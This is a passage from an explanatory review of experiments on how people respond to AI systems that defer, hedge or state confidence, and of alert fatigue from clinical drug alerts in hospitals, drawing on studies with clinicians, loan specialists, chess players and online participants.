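A bigger problem is that the cases without AI always came first. Missed treatments also rose by about ten points in the group that saw every prediction, and tiredness or impatience later in the survey could account for some of the rise in both groups. On the 107 predictions that everyone saw, clinicians missed slightly fewer treatments in the later cases. This counts against a general decline, but they had mostly correct advice to help them in those cases.

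The comparison between the two groups avoids this problem because the researchers assigned clinicians at random and both groups saw the tool at the same stage. It supports the narrower conclusion that hiding mostly wrong predictions helped by reducing unneeded treatments, but did not reduce missed treatments (42% against 41%).

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may take a deferral to mean that the patient does not have the condition, even after confirming that it does not mean this. They may answer correctly once and forget a few cases later. Alternatively, the conditions that still have scores may come to mind more easily. If the screen gives pneumonia a high score and leaves heart failure blank, a clinician may treat only the pneumonia. Testing a version of the tool that withholds all three scores could help separate these explanations.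 Missed treatments should still rise if clinicians read a deferral as "no", but not if the visible scores were the cause.

Abstention may cause fewer additional missed treatments among clinicians who have used similar tools. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% with abstention. Among the 78 who had used one, missed treatments rose from 35% to 37%. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the clinicians who had used such tools were also older and more often physicians, so something other than experience with the tools may explain it.

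Abstention can still be the right policy for this tool. On the 107 predictions that everyone saw, the accuracy of clinicians' treatment decisions rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group shown every prediction and 83% in the group that received deferrals. Weighted by the number of predictions, overall accuracy was about 73% with no AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with abstention. But a simulation that assumed clinicians decide after a deferral as they do without AI would have overstated the benefit, because it would have put their accuracy on the withheld predictions at 62% instead of 55%.

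Unlike the tool in this study, a real tool cannot look up the correct diagnosis, so it would withhold more good predictions and show more bad ones. The clinicians were also answering a 20-minute online survey without a patient present. Clinicians responsible for a real patient might check a blank field more carefully, or they might be too busy to do so.

### The wording of the notice

In another setting, telling people that an AI model had deferred made them more accurate. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether pictures from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The animals can be distant, camouflaged or partly out of the frame, and wind or heat often triggers a camera when there is no animal. Each person judged 80 pictures, all of which the model had deferred. The researchers varied the message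 shown beside the pictures, using each kind of message for 20 of them.

| Message beside the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| The model deferred, plus its prediction | about 59% |

(The last two figures are worked out from averages that the researchers report.)

The notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took it as a sign that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder. They did not record how long people spent on each picture, so this remains a guess.

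Adding the model's prediction made people less accurate. Seeing the prediction without a deferral notice raised their accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right but lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. The effects were uneven because people and the model found the same pictures hard. Most people already agreed with the model where it was right, so its prediction could correct few answers. They were close to guessing where it was wrong, which made them easier to mislead.

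The researchers chose the pictures so that the model was right on exactly half of them, but it was right on 57.7% of all the pictures it deferred. If a prediction always raises people's accuracy by 5.1 points when it is right and lowers it by 8.7 when it is wrong, showing predictions improves accuracy once the model is right on more than 63% of the cases it defers. At 57.7%, showing them would have lowered accuracy by less than one point. A tool that defers too readily will often be right on more than 63% of the cases it defers, and hiding its predictions will then make its operators less accurate.

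The wildlife task had only one question, so a deferral notice appeared with no other AI output. In the hospital survey, the notice appeared beside scores for other conditions, and Jabbour and colleagues argue that results from the simpler setting do not carry over directly. Bondi and colleagues also think their specific findings are unlikely to hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. They gave the survey to two experts who worked with the Serengeti pictures. The notice helped both, but two people are too few to show whether it helps experts in general.

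### The selection of cases

In a third experiment, knowing about the deferral made almost no difference. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 196 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as airplane, bear and boat. An AI system that used learning to defer left people the photographs that a typical person seemed more likely than the system to get right. Two groups each labeled 20 of these, but only one group knew that the AI had chosen them. A third group labeled 20 photographs picked at random.

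| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction with the task (1 to 5) | Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the AI, people told | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Chosen by the AI, people not told | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Picked at random | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

The groups that received the AI's selection were about 17 points more accurate. They were also more satisfied and had more *self-efficacy*, or confidence in their own ability to do the task. Since the told and untold groups hardly differed, the selection of photographs must explain nearly all of these differences. The AI had selected photographs that people are good at, and it would have got only 60% of them right itself. Together, people and AI were right on 80.0% of photographs, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone.

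Hemmer and colleagues argue that self-efficacy caused part of the improvement in accuracy. But they measured it after the task, when people who had found the photographs easy had good reason to feel capable. Even by their own estimate, self-efficacy accounts for only about 0.5 of the 3.4 extra photographs that the told group got right.

The notice helped in the wildlife study but not here, possibly because Bondi's participants saw it on half of their pictures. If the notice works by telling people where to concentrate, they could spend more effort on the marked pictures and perhaps less on the others. Hemmer's participants knew that the AI had passed them every picture they had to label, so they couldn't use that information to decide which pictures needed more effort. If this explanation is right, a notice will do little for a reviewer who sees only deferred cases. The two tasks also differed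 in other ways, and neither team tested this explanation.

Clinicians in the hospital survey also reacted differently to being handed work, rating cases as slightly harder when the tool withheld predictions than when there was no AI (1.27 against 1.17 on a four-point scale). Hemmer's system gave people photographs because they were likely to get them right, whereas the hospital tool withheld predictions because the predictions were wrong. Clinicians working without AI made the right treatment decision 76% of the time where the tool was mostly right, but 62% where it was mostly wrong. This fits Chatrath and colleagues' warning that deferred cases may be harder for people too.

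### When most deferred cases are alike

Deferral systems can also send people too many similar cases. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) report in *Too Much of the Same* that these systems tend to defer a disproportionate share of whatever was rare in their training data. They tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

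If collapsed lungs were as rare in the test images as in training, they would appear in only about 12% to 16% of the images deferred to reviewers. That mix would still be more balanced than the hospital's ordinary stream of X-rays.

The mix of deferred cases became much more lopsided in a test with pictures of galaxies, which people classify as smooth or non-smooth, when the researchers removed one class from most of the training data. That class's share of the deferred pictures rose from about half to about 90% with two of the methods and to 67% with the third. A clinic could face something similar if a kind of patient is common there but was rare in its tool's training data.

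Pesenti and colleagues then tested how such a set of deferred cases affects people's decisions. They analysed the answers of 226 people who each classified 150 galaxy pictures that an AI had deferred. For one group, half the galaxies were smooth. For the others, either 90% were smooth or 90% were non-smooth. Nobody was told during the task whether their answers were right.

| Pictures in the set | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Overall accuracy |
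|---|---|---|---|
| Half smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the others.)

People did worse on whichever class made up most of their set and tended to do better on the other. With the two classes weighted equally, average accuracy was 75% in the even set and about 74% and 72% in the lopsided ones, so people were still nearly as good at telling the galaxies apart. But they had shifted their answers towards the rare class, and because nine in ten pictures belonged to the common one, overall accuracy fell by nine or ten points.

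A one-sided set might produce two known psychological effects, which lead to opposite mistakes. The *prevalence effect* appears when people search for something rare, such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour on a mammogram. When no more than about 10% of the images contain a target, searchers miss it more often and give up sooner. This effect would cause more errors on the rare class, which is not what happened with the galaxies.

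The *test-taker's effect* is named after multiple-choice exams. A student who has marked "B" five times in a row starts to doubt the sixth "B", because a run of identical answers does not look random, and may change a correct answer to a wrong one. The galaxy results fit this effect better. People shown the set that was 90% smooth answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time. They would have answered "smooth" about 67% of the time if they had judged each kind of galaxy as accurately as the people shown the even set, so difficulty telling the galaxies apart does not fully explain why their answers were so close to an even split.

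Pesenti and colleagues also analyzed people's switches from one answer to the other. In the lopsided sets, a switch was less likely to be correct the longer the run of identical answers before it. Longer runs had no such effect in the even set. This pattern would be expected if people sometimes switched because the run felt too long, but the researchers did this analysis after seeing the main result and do not regard it as conclusive. Another possibility is that people compare each galaxy with the ones they have just seen, so that after twenty smooth ones a faint smudge looks like a spiral arm.

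The prevalence effect could still cause harm in deferral, despite the experiment's result. The galaxy was always in the middle of the picture, so nobody had to search for it, but a radiologist may have to look for a faint line at the edge of a lung. In a pile of mostly healthy X-rays, the prevalence effect would make reviewers miss sick patients, while the test-taker's effect would make them call healthy patients sick. A hospital should therefore check which error its reviewers make before trying to correct it.

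Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that deferred cases may not be evenly mixed. This should weaken the test-taker's effect, since people would have less reason to distrust a long run, but it could strengthen the prevalence effect by confirming that the rare class is rare. The study did not test this suggestion. They also suggest designing deferral systems that allow for the effect of the mix on human accuracy. In the earlier rule for when to answer, h, the fallback's accuracy on a case, would then depend partly on what else the system had deferred.

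### Pointing to a decision without making it

Withholding an answer can be useful when the system still shows people which decisions need thought. *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example, an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries. Chess programs play far better than people, so the advice was highly accurate and the researchers could measure the quality of every move. Players completed full games under three conditions. In some games, the AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged the same moments as important but named no move. In the rest, players had no help.

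Naming the move and flagging the moment were both better than giving no help. Naming the move improved the immediate move most, but players then made more mistakes on the moves that followed and took longer over them. A strong move often depends on a plan, and someone who copies the move without working out the plan has to continue from a position they don't fully understand. Flagging the moment improved the immediate move by less, but players also did better on later moves.

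Expert players benefited over 70% as much from flags as from named moves, while weaker players benefited less from flags and often needed more explicit help. Poulidis and colleagues add that flags take time and effort to use. A pilot about to collide with another aircraft has no time to think carefully and needs an instruction to turn.

A flag in chess differs from most deferrals. The program had identified the best move and flagged only the moments when finding it mattered, so a player who saw a flag could rely on there being something to find. An operator usually learns from a deferral only that the system is unsure, and the photograph or patient's file may contain nothing that would settle the question. The chess result therefore supports withholding answers to make skilled people think, but it provides little evidence about systems that withhold answers because they don't have them.

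A later experiment, described in *AI-Enabled Chess Training* on Poulidis's website, looked at learning over a longer period. More than 200 students at chess clubs trained on the same app for 12 weeks. All received alerts when a position contained an important opportunity, and half could also press a button to see the best move. Students with alerts alone improved by 64%, and those with the button by 30%. The button group also completed fewer training games, so less practice may explain part of the gap.

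After each flagged move, the app told the students whether they had found the best move and, if not, showed it to them with an explanation. A decision aid that has a useful answer could likewise ask for the operator's judgement before showing its own. The operator would have to think about the case but would still get the answer, although the extra step takes time that a busy clinic may not have.

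When a tool has no useful answer, it can still display what needs attention. The message "The model defers to you" meant that the tool had not answered one of three questions, but some clinicians may have read it as "no". A message such as "Heart failure not assessed: please check for it" would be harder to misread and would work more like the flag in the chess games. None of these experiments tested such a message, but a hospital could do so cheaply by randomly assigning staff to see one of the two messages and comparing how many treatments each group misses.

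## How low stated confidence changes what people do with advice

A tool can answer every case and still achieve little if people ignore its answers. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished this disuse from *misuse*, which is relying on a machine where it is unreliable. Stated confidence can cause misuse when it is too high, because people follow wrong answers, and disuse when it is too low, because they reject right ones. The tool's accuracy is the same in both cases, so its owner has to look at what people did with the advice.

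### The same answers at 60%, 70% and 80%

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied an AI's stated confidence while keeping its accuracy at 70%. They asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60% for a randomly chosen third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest. After ten practice photographs, everyone judged 30 more without learning which answers were right.

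| Average stated confidence | Disuse | Misuse | Gain in accuracy after seeing the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 83% | 30% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 73% | 28% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 73% | 41% | 7.2 points |

Understating confidence by ten points reduced the gain by about five points here, roughly the same loss as from overstating it by ten.

The disuse figures are high even for the calibrated AI, partly because of how the researchers counted. The percentages match a count over all 21 photographs on which the AI was right, including those where the person already agreed with it and had nothing to change. If so, the average person switched to a correct answer 5.7 times with the calibrated AI and 3.5 times with the underconfident one. People working alone were right on 65% of the photographs, so they probably started out wrong on about seven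 of the 21. They therefore rejected roughly a quarter of the calibrated AI's corrections and half of the underconfident AI's, a much bigger difference than the rise in disuse from 73% to 83% suggests.

People also changed fewer of their own right answers to wrong ones with the underconfident AI, about 1.5 compared with about 2.1 with the calibrated one. This reduction was too small to make up for the corrections they missed.

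Participants reacted sensibly to the figures they saw. Someone who is right 65% of the time should usually take advice that is right 70% of the time and ignore advice that is right 60% of the time. Ten points of underconfidence were enough to make good advice look less reliable than the person's own judgment. Only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI recognised the problem, and most thought its figures were about right. They had little chance to find out otherwise, since nobody told them which answers were correct.

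### Telling people about the fault

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people how the AI's stated confidence differed from its accuracy. Before the practice photographs, those with the underconfident AI read that it was underconfident and that such an AI might state 70% confidence but be right 90% of the time. They had to stay on the page for ten seconds and tick a box confirming that they understood. After each practice photograph they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end they learned how accurate they and the AI had been.

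This time 76% of participants described the AI as underconfident, but disuse was still 80%, compared with 73% for people who had the calibrated AI and the same support. Accuracy rose by 7.0 points with the underconfident AI and by 12.5 with the calibrated one.

The 76% probably measures whether people took in the statement rather than whether they could detect the fault themselves. An AI that is right 70% of the time gets about seven of ten photographs right, and one that is right 60% of the time gets about six, which is too small a difference for anyone to detect reliably.

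People seem to have treated the disclosure as a mark against the AI in general. They rated their trust in its predictions at 4.4 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the first experiment, although the AI was just as accurate. Someone who took the statement literally would have added several points to each confidence figure and followed the advice more often. Among people with the overconfident AI who received the same support, misuse was lower (32% instead of 41%) but disuse was higher (80% instead of 73%), and the gain in accuracy was about the same. The researchers ran the two experiments separately, so comparisons between them are less reliable than comparisons within each one.

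An owner who knows that a tool is underconfident should therefore recalibrate its figures before showing them, rather than leave the operator to correct them. People who saw calibrated figures gained about 12 points in both experiments, with or without an explanation. Each group had only 42 people, and mistakes in the task hurt nobody, so the size of the benefit could be quite different in a clinic.

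### Right answers marked "low confidence"

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, expressed confidence in words instead of percentages. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After a first attempt, participants saw a suggestion supposedly from an AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the suggestions so that ten were right and ten were wrong.

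On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the suggestion's correctness, high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. On seven, the label was reversed, and on the other five it was "medium". Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the matched puzzles and by 2 on the mismatched ones.

To measure how often people rejected correct advice, the researchers took the cases in which a person's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. They then compared two outcomes:

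rejection odds = cases where the final answer was still wrong / cases where the person switched to the right answer

A value of 1 means that people rejected correct suggestions as often as they accepted them. The value was 6.29 when correct suggestions were labeled "low confidence" (mismatched labels) and 0.54 when they were labeled high confidence (matched labels). Read as plain odds, these values mean that people rejected about 86% of correct suggestions with low-confidence labels and 35% of those with high-confidence labels. The published formula divides one set of odds by another, which may exaggerate the contrast. If so, the shares would be nearer 71% and 42%. On either reading, people usually rejected correct suggestions labeled low confidence and usually accepted those labeled high confidence.

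The 20-point gain is probably larger than recalibrating a real tool would produce, because the matched labels in this experiment showed whether each suggestion was right, which even a calibrated tool cannot do.

Another problem is that everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice, so each confidence label was tied to particular puzzles. People may have rejected some of the low-confidence suggestions because those answers were hard to recognise as correct. There is some evidence that the puzzles mattered, since people were less likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong suggestion when the label was "medium" than when it was "low". Confidence alone should produce the reverse. Fregosi and colleagues also kept wrong and mismatched advice out of the first three puzzles, so it all came later, when people may have been more tired.

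Participants also rated the usefulness of each suggestion from 1 to 4. High-confidence suggestions averaged 2.48 and low-confidence ones 1.87, but matched and mismatched suggestions differed by only 0.12. A company that tuned its product to ratings like these would have much more reason to make it sound more confident than to make its confidence more accurate.

### A score or a clear signal

People can disregard even an accurate probability if it is near the middle of the scale. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested a remedy with 149 American loan specialists, who averaged 12 years of experience. The specialists decided whether to approve real past loan applications whose outcomes were known, and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. An AI model trained on about 300,000 other applicants estimated the chance that each loan would be repaid on time.

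Each specialist judged ten applications in each of five conditions, which were in random order. Specialists lost as much by approving a bad loan as by refusing a good one, so they did best by approving whenever the chance of repayment was above 50%. In some conditions the screen therefore showed only whether the AI's score was above or below a threshold.

| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
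|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and the AI's probability | 70% |
| Application and whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Application and whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Application and whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

The signal at 50 contained less information than the probability but led to better decisions. For example, suppose the AI gives an applicant a 58% chance of repaying, and a specialist who has read the same form thinks 40%. If the specialist averages the two, they get 49% and refuse the applicant. But the AI has already taken the form into account, so 58% is the better estimate and the specialist should approve. If the screen shows only "above 50", the specialist may assume the applicant is typical of that group, with perhaps an 80% chance. Averaging that with 40% gives 60%, and the specialist approves.

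The signals at 30 and 70 did no better than having no AI. The specialist should approve applicants at 65% and refuse those at 10%, but "below 70" covers both, so it is a poor guide to either. A clear signal therefore helps only if someone has first worked out the right threshold.

The signal's advantage over the probability fell from 4 points to about 3 when Dreyfuss and Hoong allowed for differences between applications, but it remained statistically significant. Decisions were also about 7% faster. The specialists still scored well below the 82% they would have reached by always following the AI at the 50% threshold. When offered a choice at the end, 69 chose the probability, 45 a yes-or-no signal and 35 no AI at all.

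The experiment suits a yes-or-no signal unusually well, because the specialists had no information about the applicants that the AI lacked. A nurse who has examined a patient often has information the tool lacks. If the tool gives a 52% chance that a mole is harmless, the nurse should usually act on a worrying examination, but if it gives 98%, the nurse may need much stronger evidence to disagree. A yes-or-no signal with a 50% threshold would be the same in both cases. The threshold must also reflect the harm of each kind of mistake, so a tool that looks for melanoma should not use 50%.

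### When a hedge helps the reader

Low stated confidence does harm when the answer is right, but can save the reader from a mistake when it is wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people and eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional search engine, with reasons and links to sources. The researchers based the answers on real chatbot replies, and four of the eight were wrong. Some groups saw hedges on a random half of the answers, regardless of whether they were right. Everyone could look things up elsewhere.

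| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% |
| Plain answers | 81% | 64% |
| Half the answers began with words like "It's not clear, but" | 78% | 68% |
| Half the answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but" | 75% | 73% |

(People without the AI sometimes gave the same answer by themselves.)

First-person hedges raised accuracy by nine points, almost to the level of people who had no AI. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

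Whether to hedge an answer depends on how likely it is to be wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, a hedge improves decisions only on answers with more than about a 26% chance of being wrong. For the impersonal hedges, the figures were 11.7 and 15.2 points, so the break-even point is about 43%. These estimates are rough and come from an exploratory analysis, but they show how hedging every answer could reduce accuracy. If a tool is right 95% of the time, putting "I'm not sure" before each answer would lower its users' accuracy by about 2.4 points.

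Part of the benefit came from people checking the answers themselves. Those in the first-person group reported using their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. An operator who could not check elsewhere would probably benefit less. People who saw the first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 instead of 3.25. The impersonal version did not have this effect.

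### Confident wrong answers and "I don't know"

An AI that never expresses doubt can also make people less willing to admit their own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong.

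In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answers appeared automatically, and the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%. When no money was at stake, people with the AI were correct about 9% of the time, compared with 28% for people without it, but they rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 instead of 30.

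Paying people for accuracy helped only a little. In one experiment, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Those without AI declined 41% of the questions, answered 27% correctly and lost about half a cent per question. Those with AI declined 8%, answered 16% correctly and lost about 6 cents per question.

This is a serious problem wherever the operator is supposed to catch the tool's mistakes. A nurse who would have called a colleague about a puzzling mole may not do so once the screen shows a plain answer. But Marcoccia and colleagues compared having AI advice with having none, and did not vary how confident the advice sounded, so their results can't show that hedged answers would have kept people willing to say "I don't know". Kim's experiment does suggest that hedges would have made some of them more careful.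 The questions were also extreme. If a tool is usually right, most people who accept its answer instead of saying "I don't know" will be better off.

### Which kinds of uncertainty people accept

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons found that people's reaction to uncertain advice depends on how the advisor expresses the uncertainty. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people forecast uncertain events with the help of advice. People thought less of advisors who were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range, gave a numerical probability, or said that one outcome was more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisors, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's summary of the work, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, mentions that people did dislike it when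 a confident-seeming advisor added "probably".

People may like an advisor without following the advice, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, also measured whether people followed it. In 12 studies, 17,615 people predicted things such as the total points in a football game. They then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human advisor, such as 45 points. Some also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In 11 of the studies, people followed the advice more often when it came with a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

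Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range lets people check their own estimate. Someone who guessed 70 points can see that 70 is well outside the model's range, which gives them a reason to change their guess. The ranges in these studies were based on real data, reasonable in size, and accompanied by a best guess. The findings therefore don't justify a tool that puts the chance of melanoma between 2% and 40% and leaves the nurse to choose.

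Words can also exaggerate a modest doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer according to the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

Every figure in the list is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the small differences mean little. The gap between 4% and 52% is too large to be chance. If a model that is right 70% of the time opens with "I'm not sure", nearly all readers may ignore its answer. But the effect of a phrase can vary. In Kim's experiment, where answers came with reasons and links, people still agreed with 73% of those that began with a first-person hedge.

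For the mole-checking tool, all this favours "benign, 80% likely" over "I'm not sure, but it looks benign". The number expresses doubt about the mole without suggesting that the tool is incompetent, and it gives the nurse something to weigh against the examination. The percentage has to be calibrated, though, because Li's participants took the percentages they saw at face value. A tool that displays 60% when it is right 80% of the time will mislead people however well it words the message.

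### Months of use

Most of these experiments gave people one short session with an unfamiliar tool, lasting about 20 minutes in Kim's study and about an hour in the loan study. Kim and colleagues call this a limitation because people may behave differently when they use a system repeatedly. The chess trial lasted 12 weeks, but it compared kinds of help, not levels of stated confidence. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* notes that earlier studies of users' reactions to abstention had not examined whether people go on to accept the advice they do receive.

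An operator might learn over months to read a tool's figures correctly, though larger errors take less time to notice. If a tool is right nine times in ten when it states 60%, ten known outcomes are nearly enough to show that something is wrong. If it is right seven times in ten, as Li's underconfident AI was, the operator needs about a hundred. In a clinic where one photograph in ten leads to a biopsy, collecting a hundred outcomes takes 1,000 photographs, or a year's work for the nurse. The operator also has to keep count, which few people do by hand.

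Experience could also reinforce the habit of ignoring low-confidence advice. A nurse who dismisses the answers the tool gives with 60% confidence will check outcomes only for patients who seemed worrying for other reasons. If the rest go home and never return, the nurse may use the tool for years without learning how often those answers were right.

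## Alert fatigue in hospitals and what it shows

Hospitals have years of records on how people respond to repeated software warnings. When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software compares the order with the patient's allergies, other drugs and test results, and may display an alert. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. *Alert fatigue* is the loss of responsiveness that results from receiving too many alerts, though researchers disagree about how it arises.

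Override rates for alerts can't predict how often operators would ignore abstentions, because the two differ in two ways. An abstention can't be a false alarm, since it makes no claim, whereas an alert warns of a danger that may not exist. Also, a doctor who dismisses an alert can go ahead with the original order, but a nurse who gets a blank screen when the system abstains still has to decide what to do.

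Alerts and deferrals both give the operator a case to check, and both become less useful when most checks find nothing. In the thousand-case example, the tool's own answer would have been wrong on 45% of the deferred cases if it deferred 100, but only 26% if it deferred 400.

### Why most alerts are false

When a danger is rare, even a good detector gives mostly false alerts. Suppose 1% of drug orders are dangerous, and a detector flags 90% of those (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the safe ones (its specificity). For 10,000 orders, the results are:

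| | Dangerous orders | Safe orders |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 990 |
| No alert | 10 | 8,910 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts are right, or about 8%. In general,

share of alerts that are right = s × d / [s × d + (1 − c) × (1 − d)]

where s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity and d is the share of orders that are dangerous. Raising the sensitivity to 100% barely helps, because the share only rises to 9%. Raising the specificity to 99% lifts it to 48%.

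Designers usually set alarm thresholds very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the "fail-safe approach".

Reviews of real alerts have found the share that were appropriate to be close to 8%. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) judged 7.3% of 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department relevant to the patient (*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*). *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) rated 5.8% of 1,799 hospital alerts both appropriate in content and relevant to the patient.

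Alerts that are right 8% of the time can still be worth reading. Clinicians would have to check 12 alerts to find one dangerous order, which takes four minutes at 20 seconds per check. But if they start ignoring alerts and heed only one in ten, true or false, the detector prevents 9 of the 100 dangerous orders. A less sensitive detector that flags 60 of the dangerous orders and 1% of the safe ones would give 159 alerts instead of 1,080, and 38% of them would be right. If clinicians heeded half of these, it would prevent 30 dangerous orders, over three times as many.

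### What override rates measure

Clinicians override most of the alerts they see. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite override rates of 49% to 96%. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found rates of 46.2% to 96.2% across 23 studies.

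Override rates for drug-allergy alerts have been especially high. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, cite a study of two large academic medical centres where the override rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. The share of alerts clinicians accepted therefore fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, report that clinicians at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 such alerts in 2023. Because the hospital and its software were different, this figure doesn't show that the earlier rise continued.

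Clinicians are right to dismiss many alerts, so a high override rate does not prove harm. In the Alabama data, 70% of the alerts concerned a drug that the patient had received before. Only 9.7% involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest involved related drugs. Many recorded allergies are also not true allergies. In Topaz, Seger and colleagues' *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (2015), 38.2% of the reactions behind the alerts were problems, such as an upset stomach, that did not involve the immune system.

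In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists, doctors or other staff judged whether overrides were appropriate. Depending on the study, they judged 63.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate for drug-allergy alerts, and 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts. Such a wide range suggests that the hospitals' alerts, the reviewers' standards or both varied greatly, so an average would mean little.

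Inappropriate overrides can harm patients. Five of the 23 studies examined adverse drug events, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more of them. Masud and colleagues cite a sixfold increase in risk. However, reviewers call an override inappropriate when the danger looks serious, so some of those patients were probably already at higher risk. For allergy alerts, Légat and colleagues found only one study of outcomes, in which overrides seldom led to harm.

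Park and colleagues' data show how a reasonable overall record can hide a serious failure. Three clinicians reviewed the patients' files and classified both the alerts and the doctors' responses:

| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Doctors responded appropriately to 92.4% of the alerts, but they ignored 15 of the 28 relevant ones. Since about 93% of the alerts were irrelevant, a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have responded appropriately about as often. So neither the override rate nor the share of appropriate responses can show whether doctors are reading the alerts.

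The 15 missed alerts are a small number, and the researchers sampled from the 20 drug alerts that doctors overrode most often. The reviewers also agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant, and less about which responses were appropriate.

Masud and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others, another sign that they were not reading the alerts closely. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often knew when an alert was coming and picked a meaningless reason for dismissing it.

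### Overload or desensitisation

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. The first, *cognitive overload*, is that clinicians receive so much information that they lack the time or attention to separate useful alerts from useless ones. The remedy would be to send fewer useless alerts or simplify the work. The second, *desensitisation*, is that an alert loses its effect as people get used to it. The remedy would then be to retire old alerts or change how they look.

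The study used records from 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. They received about 1.27 million reminders (for example, to offer a vaccine or order a test) and about 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, too few to show clear patterns.

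If overload causes alert fatigue, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they have more work, more complex work or more useless alerts. The researchers could not review over a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a stand-in for useless alerts. An alert counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. For the typical clinician, 26.2% of reminders and 31.8% of drug alerts were repeats.

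The table shows how each measure was related to the acceptance of reminders, after allowing for the others.

| Difference between clinicians | Acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Repeats make up five percentage points more of all reminders | 10% lower |
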